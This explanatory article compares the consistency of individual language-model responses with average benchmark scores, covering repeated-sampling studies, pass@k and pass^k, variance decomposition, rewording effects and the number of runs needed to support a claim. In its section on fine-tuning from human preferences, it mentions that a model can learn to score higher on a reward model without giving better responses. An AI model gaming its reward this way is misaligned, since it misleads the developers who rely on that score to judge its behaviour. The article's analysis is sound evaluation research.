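# Consistency of individual model responses versus average benchmark performance after fine-tuning

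## What an average score says about a single response

Developers compare large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, on benchmarks. These are fixed sets of questions or tasks whose answers can be marked right or wrong. The main result is usually an average score, also called accuracy, which is the share of questions the model answered correctly, mostly with one response per question. Somebody who uses the model gets one response to one question. Fine-tuning, which is further training after a model's initial training, usually raises the average, but researchers disagree about how much it improves a single response.

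### Ten answers to the same question

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) measured both average accuracy and the consistency of individual responses. They asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles in marketing and management journals was true or false, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the article's finding. They asked about each hypothesis ten times in identical words in mid-2024, when the free version ran on GPT-3.5, and ten more times in mid-2025 with GPT-5 mini.

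Mean accuracy across all ten rounds, about 7,190 responses each year, rose from 76.5% to 80%. Averaging the accuracies that the researchers plot for each round gives the same two numbers. The share of hypotheses that ChatGPT judged correctly all ten times rose from 66.3% to 72.9%.

Washington State University's press release for the study, *AI gets a D*, correctly describes that last figure as the share of hypotheses that ChatGPT got right every time. Ammon News' *Study finds ChatGPT gets science wrong more often than you think* misreports it as the share of "consistent answers". In both years, ChatGPT also got 13.9% of the hypotheses wrong all ten times, and those answers were consistent too. With them included, consistency in 2025 was 86.8%, up from 80.2%, which is what Cicek and colleagues report as consistency.

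A model is consistent if it gives the same outcome on repeated attempts, right or wrong, and reliable if it is right on every attempt that matters. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), which repeated multiple-choice questions ten times, labels a model "sure" of a question when at least nine of the ten answers agree, and warns that a sure answer can still be wrong. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the extreme case of an agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions) that fails in the same way on every task, which makes it fully consistent but useless.

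Consistency and correctness can rank systems differently. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compared systems on legal contracts, collecting twelve responses from each system on each of 93 items. A system called Jev gave the same label all twelve times on 84 items, while the language model Sonnet did so on 76. But Sonnet was right all twelve times on 70 items and Jev on 67, because 17 of Jev's consistent answers were wrong, compared with 6 of Sonnet's.

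ChatGPT's errors in *Unstable Intelligence* were somewhat more consistent than the title suggests. In 2025, a fifth of all responses were wrong, and about 70% of those errors (13.9 of the 20 percentage points) came from hypotheses that ChatGPT got wrong every time. One likely reason is that it leaned strongly towards answering "true". Its accuracy was only 16.4% on hypotheses that the original research had not supported. The share of hypotheses with mixed results fell from 19.8% to 13.2%, and on these ChatGPT was right a little over half the time in both years, roughly the rate expected from guessing.

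The study can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 mini belong to different model generations and differ in much more than their last stage of training. GPT-5 mini was a small model even by 2025 standards. The researchers also marked responses on the assumption that every published finding is true, which they list as a limitation.

### Why the same question gets different answers

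A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The software running the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called "sampling", and adds it to the text. Each new token depends on the text before it, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

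Recent models make many more of these draws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes large gains from systems that write out intermediate steps before a final answer. The added steps give two attempts more places to diverge, although quite different steps can still lead to the same result.

A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick less probable tokens. Answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token and in theory should give the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as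 "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

They traced this to the server. Computers round numbers when they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result, and that order depends on the batch size, which is how many requests the server processes together. Other people's requests can therefore change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts came out the same. The change slowed the system, and a speed test that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with their improved version.

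Queens is in New York City, so both versions of the Feynman text were right on that point. Different wording affects reliability only if it changes whether the answer is correct.

A natural quantity to track is therefore a question's success probability *p*, the chance that a given model answers it correctly on a fresh attempt. A handful of repeats only gives an estimate of *p*. For instance, a model has a 60% chance of answering a question with *p* = 0.95 correctly ten times in a row, so ChatGPT may well get some of the hypotheses in its 72.9% wrong on an eleventh try.

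### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is first trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which makes it good at continuing documents and rather bad at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a deadline in internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, gave the name and his dates in office, then stopped.

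Developers mostly use three methods, often one after another on the same model.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good responses. The model learns to predict those responses token by token, just as it earlier learned to predict ordinary text. According to Lambert, this mainly teaches the question-and-answer format and a basic ability to follow instructions.

In fine-tuning from human preferences, people compare whole responses and mark the one they prefer. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard method, in which developers use these labels to train a separate reward model that scores responses, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Unlike an example, a comparison also shows what to avoid. But the reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model can learn to score higher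 without giving better responses.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that learned judge with a program. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) lists the typical checks: running a unit test on generated code, requiring an exact match on the final answer, or scoring how much the answer overlaps with a reference. The model samples answers, the program checks them, and training makes the answers that passed more probable. RLVR only works where such a check exists, which is why so much of this research uses mathematics and coding.

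All of these methods change the probabilities from which the software draws tokens, so they can change *p* on any question, even one unlike any training example. RLVR comes closest to acting on *p* directly, because if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is the average of *p* over the training questions. But very different sets of individual *p* values can have the same average.

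### Two models that both score 80%

Two models can both average 80% on the same benchmark but differ in how consistently they answer each question. One might answer the same 80% of the questions correctly every time and always fail the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of answering any given question correctly. A single run of the benchmark would give roughly 80% for either model, so that score can't distinguish them.

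Fixed and Loose are very different products for a user. With experience, a user can learn which questions to avoid asking Fixed. Any answer from Loose might be wrong, but asking again helps. If the answers are easy to compare, taking the majority of five attempts raises Loose's accuracy from 80% to about 94%, while Fixed's doesn't change. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same point with a model that is right 60% of the time on every question, which majority voting could in principle raise to 100%.

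A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, makes the difference exact. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied it to language model tests, and Wang gives the form for answers marked simply right or wrong. Write μ for the average score. Then

μ(1 − μ) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

where E means the average over questions. The left side is the total variance of the outcome when one draws a question at random and samples one response to it. On the right, E[p(1 − p)] is the variance within questions, the part that comes from repeated attempts at the same question turning out differently. Var(p) is the variance between questions, the part that comes from some questions being harder for the model than others.

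The proof is to add two equations. Since the average of *p* is μ, E[*p*(1 − *p*)] = μ − E[*p*²]. The variance is Var(*p*) = E[*p*²] − μ². The E[*p*²] terms cancel, so the sum is μ − μ².

The average score determines the total variance but not how it splits between and within questions. At 80% the total is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For Fixed, every *p* is 0 or 1, so p(1 − p) is zero on every question and all 0.16 lies between questions. For Loose, every *p* is 0.8, so all 0.16 lies within questions. The within-question part is the chance that the model gets a randomly drawn question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

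| | Average score | Variance within questions | Variance between questions | Right ten times out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Loose | 80% | 0.16 | 0 | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT in 2025 (Cicek and colleagues) | 80% | at most 0.037 | at least 0.123 | 72.9% |

The bottom row follows from the published shares. Only the 13.2% of hypotheses with mixed results can contribute to the within-question part, which would be just 0.037 even if all of them had split five to five, so ChatGPT was much closer to Fixed than to Loose on this task.

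The gap between a model's average score and its consistency depends on the task as well as the model. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 467 long tasks that require a series of dependent calls to other software, with five runs per task. The share of tasks that GPT-5 mini passed all five times was 14.6 points below its average score, while the gap for the strongest models was only 1.8 to 3.8 points. On the business hypotheses, GPT-5 mini's gap was 7.1 points, even though it had to succeed on ten attempts rather than five.

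The split also depends on the temperature. Miller works through a true-or-false test on which *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average is 50% and the total variance is 1/4, of which 1/6 lies within questions and 1/12 between them. At temperature 0, the model always gets questions with *p* above one half right and all others wrong. The within-question variance drops to zero and the between-question variance triples to 1/4. The model is then perfectly consistent, but its average is still 50%. Wang saw a similar shift in real data when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a code-understanding benchmark. Most of the variance came from repeated sampling at temperature 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, while the total was about the same.

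Wang pooled models of similar accuracy and found that their success probabilities on individual questions roughly follow a U-shaped curve, with many questions near 0, many near 1 and fewer in the middle. The simplest version of that curve splits the variance equally, so a model with 80% accuracy would have a variance of 0.08 within questions and 0.08 between them. The clustering at the two ends was stronger among the more accurate models. I expect the pattern to hold only loosely for any individual model, since pooling can blur the differences between models.

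### Three ways an outcome can change

So far, the user has repeated the same question, in the same words, to the same model. In that case *p* stays the same, and any change in the outcome comes from random sampling (or, at temperature 0, from changes in the server's load).

Rewording the question is different because it gives the model a different text to continue, which can change *p* itself. A model might solve a problem nine times in ten with the benchmark's wording but half the time with a customer's. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) therefore treats wording as a separate source of variation, alongside the choice of question and plain repetition. Variants count as rewordings only if they keep the task, the inserted content and the answer format the same. Averaging over many wordings makes a benchmark score more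 precise, but it doesn't help the customer, who types only one of them.

When a developer replaces a model with a retrained version, *p*, the probability of a correct answer, may change on every question at once. Suppose an update raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 on 200 questions of a 1,000-question benchmark and lowers it from 1 to 0.6 on another 100. The expected number of correct answers goes up by 80 and down by 40, so the average score improves by four percentage points. But a user whose work depends on those 100 questions can now expect wrong answers 40% of the time, whereas the old model always answered them correctly.

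Telling such a loss apart from bad luck takes repeated attempts with both versions. If Loose answers the same benchmark twice, with no retraining in between, about 16% of the questions will go from right to wrong by chance. Researchers call a question that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. Counting negative flips from one response per version mixes real losses with these chance changes.

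The ChatGPT study had ten responses from each version, and the scores of individual hypotheses in the two years correlated at 0.77. That correlation is high, but individual scores could still have changed considerably. ChatGPT got 13.9% of hypotheses wrong every time in both years, but the published percentages don't show whether these were the same hypotheses.

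## How the reliability of single responses is measured

Asking each question more than once reveals the difference between Fixed and Loose, the two imaginary models that both average 80%. Researchers measure this difference with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

If a model has success probability *p* on a question and the attempts are independent, all k succeed with probability p^k and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the questions in a benchmark gives

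pass@k = E[1 − (1 − p)^k]

pass^k = E[p^k]

For a single attempt (k = 1), pass@k and pass^k both equal the average score. As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of questions the model can ever get right, while pass^k falls towards the share it always gets right.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, credit pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models trained on code, and pass^k to τ-bench, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues released in 2024. Each measure suits the kind of work it was introduced for. A programmer with a good test suite can have a model write ten programs and keep one that passes, so one success in ten is enough. τ-bench simulates customer service. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), who ran agents on it for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, list refunds, booking changes and cancellations among its tasks.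 An agent that refunds the wrong booking can't always undo the damage by trying again.

### Estimating the two measures from a few runs

The exact value of *p* is unknown, so testers run each question n times and count the successes, c. Substituting c/n for *p* makes pass^k too high on average, because p^k curves upwards and an overestimate of *p* raises the result more than an equally large underestimate lowers it. The same substitution makes pass@k too low on average.

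Counting groups of runs avoids the problem. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The share of those groups that contain only successes is an unbiased estimate of p^k, and the share that contain at least one success does the same for pass@k:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimates are right on average because every group of k runs consists of k independent attempts. Suppose a model gets a question right in eight of ten runs. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, 56 contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power would have given 33%.

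The method needs at least k runs per question, so five runs aren't enough to estimate pass^10 without extra assumptions. The ChatGPT study used ten runs per hypothesis, so the 72.9% of hypotheses that ChatGPT judged correctly every time in 2025 is an estimate of its pass^10.

### What an average score guarantees

If a model's average score is μ, its pass^k must be between μ^k and μ. It can't exceed μ because *p* is between 0 and 1, so *p*^k is never larger than *p*. And since *p*^k curves upwards, its average over all questions is at least μ^k. Fixed reaches the upper limit because each of its *p* values is 0 or 1, while Loose is at the lower limit because all of its *p* values are the same.

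| Average score | Lowest possible pass^10 | Highest possible pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.7% | 80% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 90% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 95% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 99% |

An average of 80% indicates almost nothing about whether a model will succeed ten times in a row, while an average of 99% is much more informative. To guarantee a pass^10 of 90% for every possible spread of *p*, the average must be at least about 98.95%.

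With two attempts per question, pass^2 equals μ − E[p(1 − p)], the average score minus the variance within questions. pass@2 equals the average plus the same amount, so the two add up to 2μ. Running each question twice is therefore enough to split a benchmark's total variance into its two parts, although two runs provide very little information about any particular question.

### Asking the same question in other words

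The measures above use identical wording for every attempt, but different people rarely word a question the same way. Faghih and colleagues measure a question's "accessibility", the probability that a model answers it correctly in a randomly chosen wording with the same meaning. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite questions from six benchmarks, discarded rewrites that shared more than 80% of their words with the original, and kept only those that GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini judged to ask the same thing. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic checks on 97–98% of 1,072 pairs. This left between 106 and 902 questions per benchmark, typically with seven to ten wordings each, and 18 to 21 models answered them all at temperature 0.

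A model's accessibility profile is the full set of its accessibility values. The researchers draw it as a reliability curve, R(τ), which gives the share of questions with an accessibility of at least τ. The left end of the curve is the share of questions that the model gets right in at least one tested wording. The right end, called the reliable share, is the share it gets right in every tested wording. The area under the curve is the average accessibility.

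The original wording is one of those tested, so the ordinary benchmark score must lie between the two ends. The gap between them is the share of questions that a model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others. For the median model, this was 55% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 37% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. It was 20–24% on two mathematics benchmarks and one for tool use. On SimpleQA it was only 6%, mainly because the models failed most of the questions in every wording.

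A model's result on the benchmark's original wording of a question can also differ from its usual result on that question. For the median model, this happened on 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions, where the model succeeded on the original wording but failed on most wordings, or the reverse.

Faghih and colleagues then define Access@k and Reliable@k, which are pass@k and pass^k with k different wordings in place of k identical attempts. In terms of the curve,

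Access@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) R(τ) dτ

Reliable@k = ∫ kτ^(k−1) R(τ) dτ

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Access@k gives more weight to the left of the curve and Reliable@k to the right. This leads to their main theoretical result. Suppose two models have the same average accessibility and their curves cross exactly once. The model whose curve is lower on the left and higher on the right then does at least as well on Reliable@k for every k, and no better on Access@k for any k. The areas are equal, so whatever that model lacks on the left it must regain on the right, where Reliable@k counts it more heavily and Access@k counts it less.

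Fixed and Loose are a simple example if their *p* values now refer to wordings. Fixed's curve is flat at 80%, while Loose's stays at 100% until τ reaches 0.8 and then drops to zero, so the curves cross once. Loose does better whenever one success is enough, and Fixed does better whenever every attempt has to succeed.

### How often similar models swap places

Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of real models whose average accessibility differed by at most two percentage points. In 53% of these pairs, one model led on Access@5 while the other led on Reliable@5.

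That figure exaggerates the differences between models. Access@2 and Reliable@2 add up to twice the average, so if two models have exactly equal averages, a swap at k = 2 is unavoidable unless they tie on both measures. Near-ties in the average will therefore produce many swaps even when the models hardly differ. The size of the gaps is better evidence. In 11 of the 118 pairs, both gaps were larger than two points, and in eight of those 11, both were statistically significant.

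The largest reversal between Reliable@5 and Access@5 was between two versions of Meta's Llama on MMLU. Their averages were within 0.1 points of each other, but Llama-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of Llama-3.1 8B on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5. On the tool-use benchmark, GPT-5.4-Mini led the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B by 9.6 points on Reliable@5 and trailed it by 6.8 on Access@5. A developer who can check answers and retry might choose the Qwen model for its higher Access@5, though it would need an average of 1.92 attempts per solvable question, compared with 1.50 for GPT-5.4-Mini.

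Ordinary accuracy is a decent guide to reliability when models differ widely in accuracy, but it is much less useful when they are close. Across the whole set, the rank correlation between accuracy and the reliable share ranged from 0.83 to 0.93, depending on the benchmark. Among 164 pairs of models with accuracies within three points of each other, the more accurate model had the smaller reliable share in 40, and the difference was significant in 16.

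A reliable share also depends on how many wordings the testers tried. A question with an accessibility of 0.9 has a 48% chance of passing all seven wordings, so some questions that look reliable would fail on an eighth. Reliable shares from two studies are comparable only if both studies used similar numbers of wordings. Nobody knows how closely GPT-4.1-mini's rewrites resemble what users type.

### Does rewording matter more than repetition?

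Some of this variation could come from random sampling if models also give different answers to identical prompts. Faghih and colleagues tested this separately with GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-4o, Qwen-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B on three benchmarks. Each model answered 102 or 150 questions per benchmark. Each question had seven wordings, and the model answered each wording five times at temperature 0.7.

In 11 of the 12 combinations, two answers differed in correctness significantly more often when the question was worded differently than when the wording was the same. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, they differed 6.6% of the time with identical wording and 17.2% with different wordings. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 1% of questions right, so correctness had little room to vary.

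Five attempts in five wordings produced an Access@5 1.1 to 9.7 points higher than five attempts in one wording, and a Reliable@5 0.5 to 11.3 points lower. The experiment's contribution is the size of these differences. Their direction was predictable, because changing the wording adds to the variation from sampling, so in the long run it can only raise disagreement or leave it unchanged. A pass^k score from identical prompts will therefore be too optimistic for a service whose users phrase their requests differently.

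Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the wording effect. In the same tests, repeated runs of one wording at temperature 0 differed in correctness in 0.2–4.9% of cases, while runs with different wordings differed in up to 16.4%.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, tested 13 models on four benchmarks. Rewording the questions typically changed accuracy by less than five points. But up to 23% of individual questions received a different mark, and the model's answers conflicted in up to 47% of the sets of rewordings.

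They also define two flip rates, which treat the most common result across all wordings as the model's usual answer. One is the share of originally correct questions on which the usual answer is not correct, and the other is the share of originally incorrect questions on which it is. These flips can nearly cancel out in average accuracy. GPT-3.5 got 52.3% of TruthfulQA questions right in the original wording and 52.7% by majority across wordings, but the two results differed on 16.5% of questions. Gains must have exceeded losses by about 0.4 points, so losses were at most about 8 points, or roughly 15% of the originally correct answers.

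That 15% is an upper limit because not every mismatch involves a correct answer. The factual benchmarks have a third mark for questions that the model did not attempt. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's mismatch rate was 21.8%, but it was right on 9.1% of the questions originally and 6.8% by majority. Even if no question was in both groups, at least a quarter of the mismatches must have been switches between a wrong answer and no attempt. A user would notice such a switch, but no correct answer is lost.

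### A consistency score and its correction

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, use "reliability" more broadly. Their framework covers consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether a system can identify when it is likely to fail) and safety. Using it, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of the twelve metrics, outcome consistency, is based on successes and failures across repeated runs of the same task, as pass^k is. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

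An earlier version of the paper took the variance of each task's outcomes, divided it by p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the observed success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. The aim was to separate consistency from capability. But outcomes that are only right or wrong leave nothing to separate, because the success rate already determines their variance. With K runs, the usual sample variance is exactly K/(K − 1) times p̂(1 − p̂). The division cancels p̂, and the score of any task with mixed results is

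1 − K/(K − 1) = −1/(K − 1)

With five runs, a task with mixed results scores −0.25, whether the agent succeeded four times or three, and a task with five identical outcomes scores 1. The average over tasks therefore depended only on the share of tasks with mixed results, on a scale from −0.25 to 1. Setting negative scores to zero, or dividing by K when computing the variance, would only have changed −0.25 to 0.

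The version that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 fixes this by dividing the variance by 0.25, the largest value it can have for right-or-wrong outcomes. The score for each task then becomes (2p̂ − 1)².

| Successes in five runs | Earlier score | Corrected score | Share of pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | −0.25 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
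| 3 or 2 | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

The corrected score distinguishes four successes from three, but it tends to be too high, because variance measured over five runs is lower on average than the true variance. Loose has a true score of 0.36 but an expected score of 0.49. The score also depends on accuracy. A model with an average of 95% can't have a true score below 0.81, however its failures are spread across tasks, while one at 50% can score zero. The paper's appendix still describes the old aim of normalising by "the maximum possible variance at a given accuracy level". Averaging the variance over all tasks before dividing by μ(1 − μ) would come closer to that aim, and would give Fixed a score of 1 and Loose a score of 0 at any average accuracy.

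The last column in the table uses a different approach. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) averages the similarity between all pairs of outputs for the same task. For right-or-wrong outcomes, this average is the share of pairs in which both attempts succeeded or both failed. The share is an unbiased estimate of p² + (1 − p)², and doubling it and subtracting 1 gives an unbiased estimate of the quantity that Rabanser and colleagues want to measure. The approach also works for whole texts if the tester has a good way to score their similarity.

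Raj and colleagues add a statistical test of whether a system is perfectly consistent. The test has limited use for right-or-wrong outcomes, because a single disagreement already proves that the system is not perfectly consistent. It is harder to know what a tester can conclude after seeing no disagreement.

A metric meant to detect flips in individual results can miss them if it relies on averages. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording by dividing accuracy on reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals. By that method, GPT-3.5's results on TruthfulQA would score about 0.98 out of 1, although nearly 31% of its sets of rewordings contained conflicting results.

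### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a model answers a question n times without a failure. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of q for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the bound is about 3/n.

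| Runs without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Many agent studies use five runs, but five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost one in two. To claim a rate below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even then, a service that handles a million such requests a day could still fail about a thousand times daily.

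If a model answers 200 questions five times each and never fails, the 1,000 clean runs put its average failure rate on those questions below about 0.3%. It could still fail 45% of the time on any particular question, because each question has only five runs. The 0.3% bound also assumes that the runs are independent and made under the conditions in which people will use the model. A thousand repeats of one prompt at temperature 0 give very little information about how the model will handle other wordings.

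Common failures show up in far fewer runs than rare ones, but measuring their rate still takes many runs. Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-4o 41 data-science questions 100 times each at temperature 1. They scored each response on whether the model finished, whether the answer was right and whether the code ran. On medium-difficulty charting questions and hard questions about predictive models, good and failed responses came up almost equally often. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the 41 questions cover several task types and three difficulty levels, so there are few in each group. Even with 100 runs, the margin of error on a 50% success rate is about ten percentage points either way.

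Faghih and colleagues tested two wordings each for half of a benchmark's questions, which takes as many responses as one normal run. On all but the smallest of their six benchmarks, this gave about as precise an average as the full benchmark did. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, it also recovered the share of questions that each model got right in both wordings. Asking many questions twice each is an efficient way to learn how inconsistent a model is overall, but showing that it will reliably handle one specific request takes many repeats of that request.

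### Refusals that change from run to run

A model that refuses a harmful request once may not refuse it the next time. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, collected 100 responses per prompt at each of several temperatures and counted unsafe responses as failures. The failure rate fell from about 7.6% at temperature 1.0 to about 6.8% at 0.7, and was still about 5.5% at 0.

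One response per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate if the temperature matches real use. Repeated responses to each prompt are needed to tell whether the failures follow Fixed's pattern or Loose's. Broadwater, an independent researcher, is therefore only partly right to argue that safety benchmarks understate the risk because they typically take one to three responses per prompt.

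A few repeats can easily miss an occasional failure. If a model gives an unsafe response to a particular prompt 5% of the time, three responses will contain no failure in 86% of tests. With 100 responses, the chance of missing it drops to 0.6%. Broadwater's comparison of four models therefore takes 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, but only 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, on the reasoning that failures appear sooner when responses vary more. That reasoning supports using fewer responses to find failures but not to rule them out, because 20 responses without a failure still leave an upper bound of 14% on that prompt's failure rate.

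### When one run ranks two models wrongly

Random variation also affects comparisons between models. *ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models using the same simple prompting and, separately, ten reasoning strategies (procedures for prompting a model and searching through its answers) on GPT-4.1 Nano. It ran every configuration 30 times on six tasks, from arithmetic puzzles to sonnets.

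On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, o4-mini outscored its nearest competitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 88% of paired runs. Someone who ran each model once would therefore fail to rank o4-mini first about one time in eight. The best strategy, ReAct, beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of pairs.

If run scores roughly follow a bell curve, averaging three runs of each model would raise the 88% win rate to about 98%, and averaging five runs of each strategy would raise the 77% win rate to about 95%. These win rates come from one benchmark, and models would rarely swap ranks if the gap between their scores were larger, but would do so more often if it were smaller.

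Repeated runs were still necessary at temperature 0, where scores varied about as much as at 0.7, and in some cases more. Potamitis and colleagues conclude that token sampling isn't the main cause of this variation. The batch-size effect that Thinking Machines traced is one plausible alternative.

They also broke down the variance in individual item scores. For the models, about 72% came from differences between benchmarks, models and items, and from interactions among these. Differences in overall scores between runs accounted for only 0.6%. Nearly all of the rest, 26.7%, was unexplained, and is most naturally read as mainly the same model scoring differently on the same item from run to run.

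Such changes largely cancel out in a benchmark's total, so a steady score is poor evidence of steady answers. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, Loose's score on any one run would typically differ from its long-run average by only about 1.3 percentage points. But between two runs, 32% of its answers would change from right to wrong or wrong to right.

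## The view that better averages bring reliable responses

One view is that developers should mainly keep raising the average benchmark score, because the room for inconsistency shrinks as the average approaches 100%. A model that averaged 100% would answer every question correctly on every attempt, so it would have no inconsistency.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that "marginal gains in single-step accuracy can compound into exponential improvements" in the length of task a model can complete. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) that reinforcement learning "can give us expert human reliability and performance, given the right feedback loop". He added that researchers had shown this conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics. Neither source claims that a high average is enough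 by itself to make responses reliable.

### What a high average guarantees

Write ε for the average failure rate, so that the average score is 1 − ε. The chance that at least one of k attempts fails can't exceed the sum of the k separate chances of failure. Averaged over the benchmark, that sum is kε, which gives

pass^k ≥ 1 − kε

The bound μ^k given earlier is slightly higher, but it assumes that repeated attempts at a question are independent. The simpler bound holds even if failures tend to occur together. It also applies to a user who asks k different questions, as long as each comes from the same mix as the benchmark.

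| Average score | Attempts | Simple bound, 1 − kε | Bound with independent attempts, μ^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 90.4% |
| 99% | 100 | 0% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 99% | 99.0% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 90% | 90.5% |

A high average also limits how many questions can be unreliable. If average accuracy is 99.9%, at most 1% of the questions can have a failure rate of 10% or more, because a larger group would by itself push the average failure rate above 0.1%.

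The Princeton researchers, who criticize this view, accept part of it. In *New Paper*, a blog post about their reliability framework, they write that reliability would become "a non-issue" for unsupervised, high-stakes work if agents were 99.9% to 99.999% accurate, but they doubt that agents are on track to get there.

On hard agent tasks, current averages are far too low to guarantee reliable responses. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran 11 models eight times on auditing tasks, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 69%. That average guarantees a pass^8 of only 5%. The measured pass^8 was 44%, higher than that minimum because many of the failures fell on the same tasks. The second argument for the view is that stronger models tend to fail less erratically as well as less often, which can only be tested with repeated runs.

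### Stronger models on the same tasks

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest support for this view. It covers the task of finding which component caused a failure in an online service built from many small programs. The study compared GPT-6 Luna, a mid-tier model, with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol on 90 cases from eight public datasets. Each model attempted every case three times with an agent that queried the data in SQL, a database language, and three times with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A run succeeded if the first component it named was a root cause.

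| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, SQL agent | 68.5% | 84.1% |
| Average score, Codex | 68.9% | 87.0% |
| Cases solved in some runs but not all | 32–36% | 7–8% |

The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points. The share solved all three times, calculated by subtraction, rose from about half to roughly 80%. Most of the improvement in the average therefore came from cases that Luna already solved some of the time.

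Some of the fall in mixed results was inevitable, because a higher average leaves less room for them. If p is the probability of success on each attempt, three attempts at a case give mixed results with probability 3p(1 − p), so the expected share of mixed cases is three times the variance within questions. For Luna, this variance was about half of the total. If the proportion had been the same for Sol, 17–22% of cases would have had mixed results. The actual figure was 7–8%, so Sol's remaining failures were also much more concentrated on particular cases.

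Sol differs from Luna in tier as well as version number. *FIRE* (2026), a study of rules that steer agents while they run, also treats Sol, Terra and Luna as tiers. The difference between Sol and Luna is therefore closer to what a user gets by paying for a better model than by waiting for the next generation of the same one. The comparison also covers only one type of work.

*FIRE* also illustrates why a rising average often brings consistency. Its rules raised Sol's pass^2 on a suite of 87 tasks by 9.2 points but its pass@2 by only 1.2. The average lies halfway between the two, so it must have risen by 5.2 points, almost entirely through tasks that Sol had previously solved in one of its two attempts. Once a model can solve most tasks at least occasionally, its average can't rise much unless it solves them more reliably.

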